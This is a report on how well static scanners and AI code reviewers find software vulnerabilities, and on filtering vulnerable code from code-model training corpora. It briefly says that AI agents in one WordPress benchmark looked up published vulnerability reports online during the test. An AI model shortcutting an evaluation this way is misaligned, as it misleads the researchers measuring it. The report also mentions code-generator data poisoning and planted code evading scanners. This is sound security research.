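Rice's theorem is more relevant to missed flaws when a rule only approximates the flaw, because designers then have to choose between misses and false alarms. CodeQL's designers made such a choice by having it assume that pointers are valid. If it had treated every pointer as possibly null, it would have flagged the faulty code in Nagios, along with a huge amount of safe code. Undecidability explains why some such choice is unavoidable, but not why CodeQL misses this particular bug, since a more detailed analysis could follow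 the null pointer from the caller to the function.

A timeout can also be mistaken for undecidability. On the BlueZ code with the missing check, two of the 98 queries in CodeQL's 2026 release were still running after 12 hours. They were computing the possible ranges of numbers and were still deriving new facts after almost 19,000 rounds. Without those two queries, CodeQL finished normally. A technique such as widening can make such an analysis stop sooner but makes it less precise. This method was too slow for this code, but another method might still settle the question.

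Cui and colleagues provide more evidence that many errors are avoidable. They studied 350 errors that developers had fixed in three Java scanners, 80 of them misses and 270 false alarms. About 29% happened because the scanner did not handle some feature of the language or a library, and 6% because the description of the rule was wrong. Since all 350 were fixed, no theorem made them unavoidable, but the sample leaves out any errors that were too hard to fix.

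### Vulnerabilities that nobody has found

These tests count only vulnerabilities that somebody has already found or planted, so a scanner's recall on known vulnerabilities could be higher or lower than its recall on all the vulnerabilities in the same code.

The share of vulnerabilities that scanners miss could be higher than tests show. Researchers find some vulnerabilities with scanners and fuzzers, and a test built from those vulnerabilities favours the tools that found them. Subtle flaws that neither people nor tools notice never get a CVE, so they never enter a test. Hassler and colleagues say that no test on real vulnerabilities can correct for this, because nobody can know what the undiscovered ones are like.

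The true miss rate could also be lower. Many careful projects run scanners before they publish a new version and fix what the scanners find. Those flaws don't become CVEs either, so the tests leave out many of the scanners' successes. This matters for training data because many people who put code on GitHub have never run a scanner on it, so their code may have more of the simple flaws that scanners catch easily, such as a database query built by joining strings.

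Undiscovered vulnerabilities can also inflate the measured false-positive rate. A repaired file may still contain other flaws, and if a scanner flags one, the test counts a correct alert as a false alarm. Firouzi and Ghafari partly avoided these problems by having a reviewer read every sample, including those with no reported flaw. Language models may make such review affordable for much larger amounts of code.

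## Do AI code reviewers find what scanners miss?

AI code reviewers find many vulnerabilities that scanners miss, including a few in software that its developers had scanned for years. Like scanners, they can't be right about every program. They also miss some vulnerabilities that scanners catch, raise false alarms, and can give different answers about the same code.

### How a language model reviews code

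A scanner applies rules that people wrote in advance. A language model instead writes a judgment of the code it receives, drawing on what it learned from huge amounts of code and writing about code. Developers often run the model as an agent, which can open files, search the project and run commands, then decide what to look at next based on what it finds. An agent reviewing `find_user` with access to the whole project can search for the callers and check whether the name comes from a web request.

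A model can also use clues that most scanner rules ignore, such as comments and function names. This helps when the flaw is a missing check. If all but one of the functions that delete documents first confirm who owns the document, a model can flag the exception as a likely mistake. A scanner could do this only if somebody had already written a rule about ownership.

### Why the halting proof applies to AI reviewers

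The halting proof covers every algorithm that always finishes, however it works inside. A language model is an algorithm too, because a computer calculates its output step by step, and a time limit ensures that an agent finishes. A perfect AI detector of out-of-bounds writes would therefore solve the halting problem, just as a perfect scanner would.

The proof also applies to AI reviewers that pick their words partly at random, as models usually do. Suppose such a reviewer gave the right verdict more than half the time on every program. It can make only a limited number of random choices before its time runs out, so a computer could in principle try every combination of choices and take the more common verdict. That would be a perfect detector with no randomness, which is impossible. Every AI reviewer therefore has programs on which it is right no more than half the time, though it can still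 be right about programs that a particular scanner gets wrong.

### Four known flaws in WordPress plugins

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind more than 40% of websites. Each plugin had one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The models worked as agents with access to the plugin's full source code. Each model reviewed each plugin three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports. The researchers also ran the free edition of Semgrep with three public rule sets.

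| Plugin | Known vulnerability | Lines of PHP | Semgrep alerts | Did Semgrep find the flaw? | Did any model find it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FormGent | Access to files outside the intended folder | 330,925 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Popup Builder Block | SQL injection | 12,156 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Responsive Lightbox | Script hidden in a visitor's comment | 17,462 | 7 | No | No |
| W3 Total Cache | Running an attacker's code on the server | 351,690 | 4 | No | Yes |

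Semgrep raised no alerts on Popup Builder Block, so a filter using these rules would have kept every file in it, including the one with the SQL injection. In the other three plugins, a filter might have deleted the vulnerable file because of an unrelated alert.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the known flaw in 38 of 60 attempts (63%). That figure includes 15 failed attempts on the Responsive Lightbox plugin. On the other three plugins, it succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts (84%). The other five models found the flaw in 35% to 48% of attempts. Two of the five prompts named the type of vulnerability to look for, and the models generally did better with those. A developer could repeat such a prompt for each common type, but each repetition adds to the cost.

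All six models missed the Responsive Lightbox flaw in all 90 attempts. The plugin escapes part of the visitor's comment to make it harmless, then edits the text in a way that can make it dangerous again. The models that examined this code classified it as safe because of the escaping. A scanner that treats escaping as a sanitizer would make the same mistake. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may be another reason the models missed it.

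The four flaws were probably not in the models' training data, because they all became public in September and October 2025, after the researchers believe that data ended. In early trials some agents looked up the vulnerability reports online, so the final prompts prohibited browsing. With only four flaws, the percentages could be very different on another set of plugins. The models produced more than 1,600 findings, and Neef and colleagues did not have time to check them all, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

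### Two benchmarks from a company that sells a scanner

Employees of Snyk, which sells the scanner Snyk Code, wrote two comparisons of it with AI reviewers in 2026. The first, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), uses Snyk Code's own 44 findings in ten small JavaScript programs as the correct answers. Snyk Code therefore scores 100% automatically, and a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that Snyk Code missed. The best Claude configuration reported 81% of the 44 findings, but this figure measures agreement with Snyk Code, not recall of real flaws.

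Two disagreements are more informative than the scores. One program joins a username into a SQL query and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`, which only prints the text. No database is involved, so SQL injection is impossible, but the models reported it in all 25 runs. Another program joins an identifier into a real SQL command that deletes a row. The models flagged it in all 25 runs, but Snyk Code did not. Tal and colleagues call this a likely gap in their product.

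The second benchmark, from *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has its own reference set of 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications, each confirmed with a working attack. To get credit, a tool usually had to locate both where the attacker's data enters and where it does harm, each to within two lines.

Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 85 when it ran its built-in security review with the model Opus 5. Together they found 101, including 16 that only Snyk Code found and 12 that only Claude Code found. Most of the 16 were each confined to a single file, and six were open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site to send visitors elsewhere. Seven of the 12 spanned several files. The set included three authorization flaws, such as letting one user reach another's records. Snyk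 Code found none of these, and Claude Code found two or three, depending on its settings.

Some of Claude Code's misses came from its instructions. Its built-in review skips one type of flaw that can make a server hang, and reports open redirects and one other type only when the model is extremely confident. Tal and colleagues replaced these instructions with a plain request for an audit and repeated the test on 19 of the applications. Claude Code then found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities, compared with 83 before the change and 87 for Snyk Code. The developer of a filter could replace the instructions in the same way.

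The two-line rule also excludes findings that would be good enough for a filter that deletes whole files, since such a filter doesn't need the line number. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's security agent Codex Security located only 34 of the 108 flaws precisely enough to meet the rule, but it named the right file for 80.

Snyk Code's recall of 82% is far above what scanners achieve on known vulnerabilities in real projects, probably because these flaws are artificial. Some came from programs written to demonstrate vulnerabilities, and Snyk employees planted the rest with the help of AI models. Some of those models were from the same families as the ones being tested, which may have made the flaws easier for the AI reviewers to find. Some of the prompts used to plant flaws included examples from a Snyk database, which may have helped Snyk Code.

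The AI reviewers also found at least seven real vulnerabilities that were in neither the reference set nor Snyk Code's reports. In six of them the attacker's data passes through code from an outside library, and in four it travels from the server to the visitor's browser. Scanners that track data through one language and one project's own code often lose track of it at these points.

### Smaller models on Python code

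Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, tested whether tools can name the type of weakness in a Python function. They gave 463 functions with known weaknesses to CodeQL, Semgrep and seven open models, each small enough to run on one graphics processor. The penalty for a wrong answer depended on its distance from the right category in the CWE hierarchy. An answer outside the hierarchy lost 17.5 points.

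CodeQL and Semgrep returned no answer for more than half of the functions. When they did return answers, those included the right category 72% of the time for CodeQL and 50% for Semgrep. On the larger set, which had 342 functions, every model had a lower total penalty than either scanner. On the smaller set, the best models had about half the scanners' penalty, while the weakest had about the same penalty as the scanners.

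CodeQL's total on the larger set was 5,981.9 points, almost exactly 342 times 17.5, so it seems to have recognized almost nothing there. This is probably because the functions came without their callers, where untrusted data often enters.

The test is weak evidence about false alarms, because every function in it had a weakness and a model lost nothing by always reporting one. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (Yohn, Flancher and colleagues, 2026) found that false alarms can be a serious problem. It compared three small general-purpose models, run on a gaming laptop, with Bandit on three Python projects. Depending on the model and project, 14% to 89% of the reports that Bandit had not made were clear misunderstandings. One model mistook `calendar.MONDAY`, a standard constant for a day of the week, for a secret left in the code. The models also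 reproduced at most a quarter of Bandit's more serious alerts, though some of those alerts may have been wrong.

These small models are much weaker than the best current ones. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

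### Different answers to the same question

A scanner with unchanged rules gives the same result each time, whereas a model's findings can change. In the first Snyk benchmark, each Claude configuration reviewed each program five times. Of the 158 findings that Snyk Code had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one. Some of the 80 may be real flaws that the model noticed only once, and others are probably false alarms.

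The WordPress results also varied between runs. Given the same prompt and plugin, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro either always succeeded or always failed in 95% of cases. Alibaba's two Qwen models did so in only 50%. In the Python study, models named the same category in all three runs for 8% to 82% of functions, depending on the model. Some of this variation wouldn't affect a filter, because it deletes the function whichever category the model names.

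If reviews are inconsistent, which vulnerable files a filter leaves in the corpus depends partly on chance. A developer could review each file several times and delete it if any review flags it. That would catch more vulnerabilities but also delete more safe code and multiply the compute required.

### New flaws in software that people had already scanned

The most direct evidence that scanners miss vulnerabilities is a flaw found in code they had already checked. There has to be a record that someone scanned the code, even if the software is old or famous.

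The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer program used on a huge number of devices. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), says in *A new breed of analyzers* that the project continuously runs fuzzing and five static analysis tools, including Coverity and CodeQL, and fixes every warning. A filter with the same tools and settings would therefore keep nearly all of curl. Yet Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent Stenberg a "huge list" of further potential issues, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI-based analyzer. Rogers had earlier reported a flaw in curl's code for a secure form of file transfer, but it did not count as a vulnerability because another fault made it unreachable.

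In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model examined 178,000 lines of curl (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). After the curl team reviewed the results, one low-severity vulnerability remained (Security Affairs, *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*). Stenberg saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. By November, Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers 34 of them. The project had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed nine.

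After years of scanning, curl still had vulnerabilities, but the confirmed ones were few and minor. Most projects on GitHub get far less attention than curl, so they probably have more flaws left, and a scanner may catch more of them.

Other discoveries are more dramatic but are weaker evidence that AI reviewers find what scanners miss. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Careful programmers had missed the bug for decades, but OpenBSD's reputation doesn't show whether static scanners had missed it too.

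Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. It has entries for Linux, FreeBSD, PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and LibreOffice, and three for ClamAV, the antivirus program that Lozhkov and colleagues ran on The Stack v2. Most of the public entries are memory errors, but some are faulty security checks, such as one that let an attacker forge certificates for any website. The ledger doesn't record whether the projects used scanners. Many large projects do, but that doesn't show that a scanner examined the faulty code and missed the flaw.

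Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but this rate does not measure how many of all the candidates are new vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is normally unreachable. Anthropic also prioritizes the most severe findings, so the rate may differ for the 31,590 candidates the firms have not reviewed. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without review by an outside firm.

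Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, is much more critical. Among the ledger's 7,349 entries, he counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, compared with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's conclusion that the program is overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's count with Anthropic's own figures and judged that only part of the criticism holds. The ledger does not include what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix when they use the model on their own software.

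For training data, the relevant count is distinct vulnerabilities, not fixes. Fixes depend on how much time maintainers have, and an unfixed flaw is still in the public code that a corpus copies. Duplicate and rejected reports matter more than missing fixes because they reduce that count.

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by November 9, and only 442, about 0.5%, came from Anthropic's work. Many of the 93,450 flaws were presumably in published code before 2026, so earlier tests that relied on known CVEs could not have counted them. We can't tell from the total how many were in code that someone had scanned.

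### The cost of reviewing a whole corpus

AI review takes far more time and money than scanning. Snyk Code scanned the 20 applications in the second Snyk benchmark in 8 minutes, while the AI reviewers scored under the same rules took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. Claude Code with Opus 5 at medium effort cost $79.60 in total, or about $4 per application.

Reviewing the 173 million repositories in the training version of The Stack v3 would cost about $690 million at $4 each. The real figure could be far lower, because many repositories are much smaller than these applications. The cheapest Claude configuration in the first Snyk benchmark, which used very small programs, cost about 6 cents per review. At that rate, reviewing the same number of repositories would cost about $11 million.

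Running a free model locally avoids fees but still takes computing time. The models that Yohn and colleagues tested took about a minute per file. At that speed, one laptop would need more than 1,200 years to review the 654 million files that Lozhkov and colleagues checked for malware. A data center could divide the work among thousands of faster machines.

A developer could reduce the cost of AI review by limiting it to the riskiest kinds of code, such as programs that handle web requests. Selecting files with a scanner wouldn't work, because the AI reviewer is meant to find vulnerabilities in files that the scanner passes.

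People would also have trouble checking the results. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it described human review as its bottleneck. A filter can delete files without this review, but then its developer won't know how much safe code it removes.

It is unclear whether anyone has published work that uses an AI reviewer to filter vulnerabilities out of a pretraining corpus. Improta and colleagues filtered with Semgrep, and Xia and Alalfi used Bandit. The 2026 comparisons all tested AI reviewers as tools for finding flaws in software, and none trained a model on the code the reviewers passed.

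## How much vulnerable code stays in a corpus after filtering?

Nobody has measured how much vulnerable code a large filtered corpus still contains. The amount could be calculated from the share of the corpus that is vulnerable before filtering, the scanner's recall and its false-positive rate, but the starting share is unknown. Published tests give rough values for recall, and filters with that recall would leave between 30% and 79% of the vulnerable functions in place.

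### The residual rate

Call the vulnerable share before filtering p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. A filter that deletes everything it flags keeps a share 1 − r of the vulnerable functions and a share 1 − f of the safe ones. The residual rate, which is the share of the filtered corpus that is vulnerable, is then:

residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a corpus has a million functions and p is 2%, so 20,000 functions are vulnerable and 980,000 are safe. The table applies the formula to three filters. Their recall figures come from tests on known C and C++ vulnerabilities, by Lipp and colleagues for the first and third rows and by Tang and colleagues for the second.

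| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Functions deleted | Vulnerable functions left | Residual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One commercial scanner | 53% | 10% (assumed) | 108,600 | 9,400 | 1.05% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 212,880 | 15,860 | 2.01% |
| Best combination of five scanners | 70% | 25% (assumed) | 259,000 | 6,000 | 0.81% |

The two assumed rates are 15 points apart because the combination flagged 15 percentage points more of the code than the commercial scanner did.

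In the second row, CodeQL deletes more than a fifth of the corpus but leaves slightly more vulnerable functions than random deletion would. Deleting the same number of functions at random would leave about 15,740 vulnerable ones. Filtering multiplies the ratio of vulnerable to safe functions by (1 − r)/(1 − f), so it lowers that ratio only if recall, r, is higher than the false-positive rate, f.

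The five-scanner filter removes 3,400 more vulnerable functions than the commercial scanner, but it also removes 147,000 more safe ones, or about 43 for each extra vulnerable function. It leaves 36% fewer vulnerable functions than the commercial scanner, but the share of remaining functions that are vulnerable is only 23% lower, because the corpus is smaller too.

The result for CodeQL may be too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues measured the tool's false-positive rate on newly repaired code rather than ordinary code. If the false-positive rate on ordinary code were 10%, the residual rate would be 1.77%. The number of vulnerable functions left would still be 15,860, because it depends only on p and recall.

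False-positive rates don't carry over well from one body of code to another. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 Python samples that a reviewer had found safe, or 7.6%. It flagged only 5% of the functions that Improta and colleagues took from The Stack, counting both safe and vulnerable ones. Its false-positive rate there must have been below 7.6% unless at least a third of those functions were vulnerable. The Python samples came from security-related tasks, which probably triggered more rules, and the rule sets also differed.

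The arithmetic also assumes that nobody planted code to escape the scanner.

### Why the starting share is unknown

The starting share, p, affects the result more than the choice of scanner does. With the commercial scanner's rates, a p of 0.1% would leave 470 vulnerable functions per million and a p of 10% would leave 47,000.

The share of vulnerable functions in a vulnerability dataset is not a reliable estimate of the share in a training corpus, because it reflects how researchers assembled the dataset. Ding, Fu and colleagues describe PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions for training and testing vulnerability detectors, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2025). PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, so 3% are vulnerable. Researchers usually build such datasets from changes that fixed a known vulnerability, and take the safe functions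 from the repaired code and the unchanged code around it. Code from projects in which nobody ever reported a vulnerability doesn't appear, although a training corpus contains a lot of it.

The number of alarms sets an upper limit on p, the share of functions that were vulnerable before filtering, but only if we know the scanner's recall. Semgrep flagged 5% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' corpus. Even if every alarm was correct, p can't be higher than 5% divided by the recall. Semgrep's recall was 54% on the AI-written Python samples that Firouzi and Ghafari checked by hand. If its recall was the same on Improta and colleagues' corpus, p was at most 9%, and at most 4.5% of the functions left after filtering were vulnerable. With a recall of 20%, the limits would be 25% and 21%.

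A developer could avoid most of this guesswork by having experts review two random samples, one of the functions the filter deleted and one of those it kept. Suppose a filter deletes 100,000 functions out of a million, and the experts find that 10% of the deleted sample and 1% of the kept sample are vulnerable. The filter then removed about 10,000 vulnerable functions and left about 9,000. That gives a starting share of 1.9%, a recall of 53% and a residual rate of 1%. At that residual rate, a sample of 2,000 kept functions would contain about 20 vulnerable ones, which is enough for a rough estimate.

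Experts make mistakes too, which is the harder problem. Ding and colleagues had three people check each function in a sample from their dataset. The reviewers could read the code before and after the repair, the CVE entry and sometimes the developers' own discussion. Someone reviewing functions drawn at random from GitHub has none of this information and will overlook some flaws.

### Tracing files to their later repairs

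Jahanshahi and Mockus avoided both scanners and expert review by looking for files that somebody had later repaired. They used World of Code, a research archive with the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. It has more than 26 billion file versions, almost 45 times as many as the full Stack v2. Their method has three steps:

1. Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, gives each version of a file a fingerprint computed from its contents. The Stack v2 includes these fingerprints, so the researchers could look up its files in the archive.
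2. For each file, they searched all projects for commits that replaced it with a newer version. A commit is a recorded change, and the programmer who makes it writes a short message to explain it.
3. If the message included a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", they treated the older version as buggy. If it included a CVE number, they treated the older version as vulnerable.

A search of all 87.2 million files in the smaller, deduplicated version of The Stack v2 found 19,944 files (0.023%) with a fix that named a CVE. The fixes came from 11,907 commits and named 6,947 different CVEs. Repaired versions would often have been easy to get, because half of the commits that updated files in the dataset dated from before mid-2020 and The Stack v2 came out in 2024.

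The researchers used random samples for the full set of 583 million files. About 17.3% of the files had a newer version, about 17.3% of the updated files had received a bug fix, and 2.4% of those fixes mentioned a CVE. Multiplying these shares gives 0.07%, or roughly 410,000 vulnerable files. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation for the smaller set gives about 24,000 vulnerable files, while the researchers counted 19,944.

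This method can catch flaws that no scanner rule describes, because it relies on a person having recognized the problem. If a commit names the CVE and adds a missing check, like the one in BlueZ, the method marks the earlier version of the file as vulnerable.

The method can also find old copies of files that have since been fixed. Programmers often copy a file into another project and don't update it when the original gets a security fix. An exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original had before the fix, so a fix in one project reveals the flaw in every exact copy. If somebody has changed even one character of the copy, its fingerprint is different and the method misses it.

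This kind of search misses many other vulnerabilities. A programmer may fix one without mentioning a CVE number or without realizing it was a security problem. The flaw may also be in a library that the file uses. Most importantly, the method can't find vulnerabilities in a file that nobody has updated, and only 10.2% of the files in the smaller set had a newer version. Among those files, about one in 445 had a fix that named a CVE, ten times the share in the whole set. More than half of all the files were first versions that nobody changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that this code was rarely used and is of low quality, but they did not test this.

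Known CVEs therefore give only a lower bound on the number of vulnerable files. The bound also becomes outdated as people discover more flaws in old code.

Even the lower bound is somewhat uncertain, because some of the 19,944 files may not have been vulnerable. The method assumes that every file changed by a CVE fix contained the flaw, but a programmer may tidy other code in the same commit. Ding and colleagues cite a check of four datasets that label every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. Only 25% to 60% of the functions labeled vulnerable actually were. The error is probably smaller for whole files, since a file with a wrongly labeled function may have the real flaw elsewhere. If only a quarter of the files were vulnerable, about 5,000 vulnerable files would remain.

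A developer can use the search to repair the corpus as well as measure it. Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend replacing each outdated file with its newer version, which removes the known flaw and keeps the code. Some updates introduce new bugs, and the newer version may need a later fix, so the developer would have to repeat the search.

Deduplication can remove the repaired version of a file and keep the vulnerable one. The two often differ by only a few lines, so a deduplication program may treat them as near-copies and keep just one. According to Hugging Face, The Stack v3 keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and breaks ties by number of forks, then license, then the age of the repository. Popular projects are probably more likely to have the repaired version, but the procedure doesn't check whether the copy it keeps has been repaired.

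### Counting lines, functions, files or projects

The vulnerable share of a corpus also depends on whether we count files, functions or lines. In a project with 100 files, each with ten functions of 20 lines, a single flaw that takes up two lines of one function makes 1% of the files, 0.1% of the functions and 0.01% of the lines vulnerable.

| Unit | Number in the project | Number vulnerable | Vulnerable share |
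| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% |
| Function | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| File | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Project | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four percentages describe the same code. The 0.023% that Jahanshahi and Mockus found is a share of files and the 3% in PrimeVul is a share of functions, which is one reason not to compare them.

False-positive rates grow with the size of the unit too. If a scanner wrongly flags 2% of safe functions, independently of one another, it flags about 18% of safe files with ten functions each, and practically every safe project with 1,000 functions. A filter that deletes whole projects would leave almost none of that size. Recall also rises, because an alarm anywhere in a vulnerable unit flags the whole unit.

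The three numbers in the formula should therefore refer to the same unit. They don't in the worked example, because no published test gives all three for functions in a training corpus. The commercial scanner's recall of 53% is the share of vulnerabilities it caught, and a vulnerability counted as caught if the scanner flagged any one of the functions it affected. A filter that deletes single functions would leave the unflagged ones in the corpus. Tang and colleagues counted an alarm anywhere in the files that a repair changed, so both of CodeQL's rates would probably be lower for single functions.

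Some vulnerabilities are spread over several functions, so no single function is the vulnerable one. One example is a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of operations that run at once. The reviewers who checked labels for Ding and colleagues put such functions in a separate category and did not count them as vulnerable. By that rule, the two-file version of `find_user` might add nothing to a count of vulnerable functions, even though the program as a whole is open to SQL injection.

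### What a scanner loses on fragments

A scanner's recall on complete programs is probably higher than its recall on the loose files and functions in a training corpus. A C file, for example, often relies on other files to define its data types and macros (abbreviations that the compiler expands), and without those files a scanner may be unable to interpret parts of the code.

The Semgrep test by Tang and colleagues resembles this situation because they gave the scanner only the files changed in a commit, not whole projects. Semgrep gave warnings in 78.96% of the 19,744 cases they scored. In about 67% of the cases it could only partly parse some of the code, and in 19% at least one rule timed out. It scanned no files in another 109 cases.

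The 78.96% is not the share of vulnerabilities that Semgrep lost. Semgrep flagged 32% of the vulnerable cases that had no warnings and 78% of those with both parsing problems and timeouts. It flagged repaired cases at almost the same rates, 32% and 79%. The rates are probably higher for cases with scanning problems because larger files produce more alarms and are also harder to scan. Measuring the loss would require scanning the same vulnerable code twice, once inside its complete project and once as a fragment.

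Scanners that need to follow compilation lose even more. In the same study, the 2026 release of Infer completed its first run without gaps in the captured code or other problems in only 786 of 20,000 cases. The researchers recovered results for most of the others, but often from code that Infer had only partly captured.

If fragments make a scanner skip some vulnerable functions, its recall falls by the same proportion. Suppose, purely for illustration, the commercial scanner in the worked example could not properly analyze a third of the vulnerable functions. Its recall would drop from 53% to 35%, and about 12,900 of the 20,000 vulnerable functions would remain instead of 9,400.

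Parsing is less of a problem for Python, where Semgrep found syntax errors in less than 1% of the functions that Improta and colleagues scanned. Missing callers still matter, as in the `find_user` example.

### Which public training pipelines look for vulnerabilities?

The documented filters for most public code models and datasets target malware, personal data or poor quality. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper about an early open code model, says that a malware detector on Hugging Face's platform identified 654 unsafe files, which the team removed before releasing version 1.2 of The Stack. Lozhkov and colleagues ran ClamAV on The Stack v2. According to *Granite Code Models* (2024), IBM also ran ClamAV on the training data for its Granite models, and removed abusive language and personal data.

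Newer pipelines check quality more thoroughly. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which introduces the Mify-Coder model, describes neural networks that score each piece of code, a parser that rejects malformed code, and test runs on some of the rest to see whether it behaves plausibly. The one-file version of `find_user` could easily pass checks like these because it isn't malware, it parses, and it works correctly for anyone who enters an ordinary name.

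At least one released model was trained on code that had been filtered for vulnerabilities. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *aiXcoder-7B* how they prepared 3.5 terabytes of source code for a code completion model. The code came from version 1.2 of The Stack and from popular GitHub repositories they had collected over a decade. They removed duplicates and deleted every file that a parser could not process. They then ran SonarQube, which looks for vulnerabilities as well as ordinary bugs and untidy code, and deleted the files it flagged.

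Their description of this step doesn't specify which SonarQube rules they used, how serious a problem had to be for them to delete a file, or how many files they deleted. With the settings that Xiong and Zhang used on the OWASP Benchmark, a filter might delete most code that resembles those programs, safe or not, while one limited to the most serious alarms might delete very little. Without the number of deleted files, or a review of some of the files that were left, nobody outside the project can estimate the residual rate.

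Public documents also cover only part of the field. Hugging Face points out that the developers of most code models never release their training data. Some developers may filter for vulnerabilities without saying so, perhaps with the commercial service from Sonar, which makes SonarQube.

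## Do models trained on filtered code still write vulnerable code?

Models trained on filtered code still write vulnerable code, but they write less of the kind that the filter's scanner flags. In the largest published experiment, filtering cut security alerts in the model's output by about 45%. Its effect on vulnerabilities that the scanner can't detect is unknown, because the researchers used the same scanner to clean the data and to grade the output.

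### Two models and 551,641 functions

Improta and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers had trained it on a huge collection of text, 87% of it code. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) one copy on their full set of 4.4 million Python functions and another on the filtered set, which was about 6% smaller.

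The original model and both copies then wrote the same 551,641 functions, given each one's description and opening line. Semgrep scanned the results. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on filtered code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions with at least one alert | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
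| Total alerts | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Share of alerts about security | 8.21% | 6.87% | 12.29% |
| Security alerts | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |

Filtering cut the share of flagged functions by 63%. The model trained on filtered code solved 50% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 51% for the model trained on unfiltered code, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

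Most of the alerts were not about security, though. Alerts about maintainability fell by 71% and alerts about good practice by 75%, but security alerts fell by only 45%, so the 63% overstates the effect on security. Security alerts may have fallen less because the filter had fewer security examples to remove. Roughly 44,000 training functions had a security alert, which is about 20% of the flagged functions and 1% of the training set.

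A security alert also doesn't always indicate a vulnerability. In one example, the task was to compute a hash, a short code, from a vehicle listing's ID number. The copy trained on everything used MD5, an old hash function, and the copy trained on filtered code used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 because attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash, which matters for digital signatures. An attacker may gain nothing from doing so if the hash only labels rows in a table of cars.

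### How much of the drop comes from the filter?

The two copies differ almost only in their training data, so the filter very probably caused most of the drop. Improta and colleagues did not train a third copy with the same number of functions deleted at random, but losing a random 6% of the examples is unlikely to cut alerts by more than half.

The experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on filtered code would behave, because both copies had already learned from DeepSeek-Coder's original training data, which the researchers could not inspect or clean. The remaining flaws could come from that data, from flaws that Semgrep missed in the fine-tuning set, or from mistakes that the model makes without having seen an example. Filtering the original data too might have a larger effect. But fine-tuning comes last and may shape a model's output more than the same amount of code would earlier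 in training, so the 45% could be too optimistic for a developer who filters only the original data.

The syntax errors show that a model can make mistakes without examples to copy. The filter removed every function in which Semgrep had found a syntax error, yet the share of such errors in the output fell only from 7.13% to 6.68%. The copy trained on the unfiltered data made these errors more than eight times as often as they occurred in its fine-tuning data. Improta and colleagues also found that this copy often wrote `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing, which human programmers rarely write.

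Models probably write vulnerable code both by repeating patterns from their training data and by leaving out necessary checks. A model that sees fewer examples of database queries made by joining strings may write fewer of them. But a model can leave out the check for whether a user is allowed to delete a record, even if its training data had no functions with that flaw. Deleting such functions would not add any examples of the check, either.

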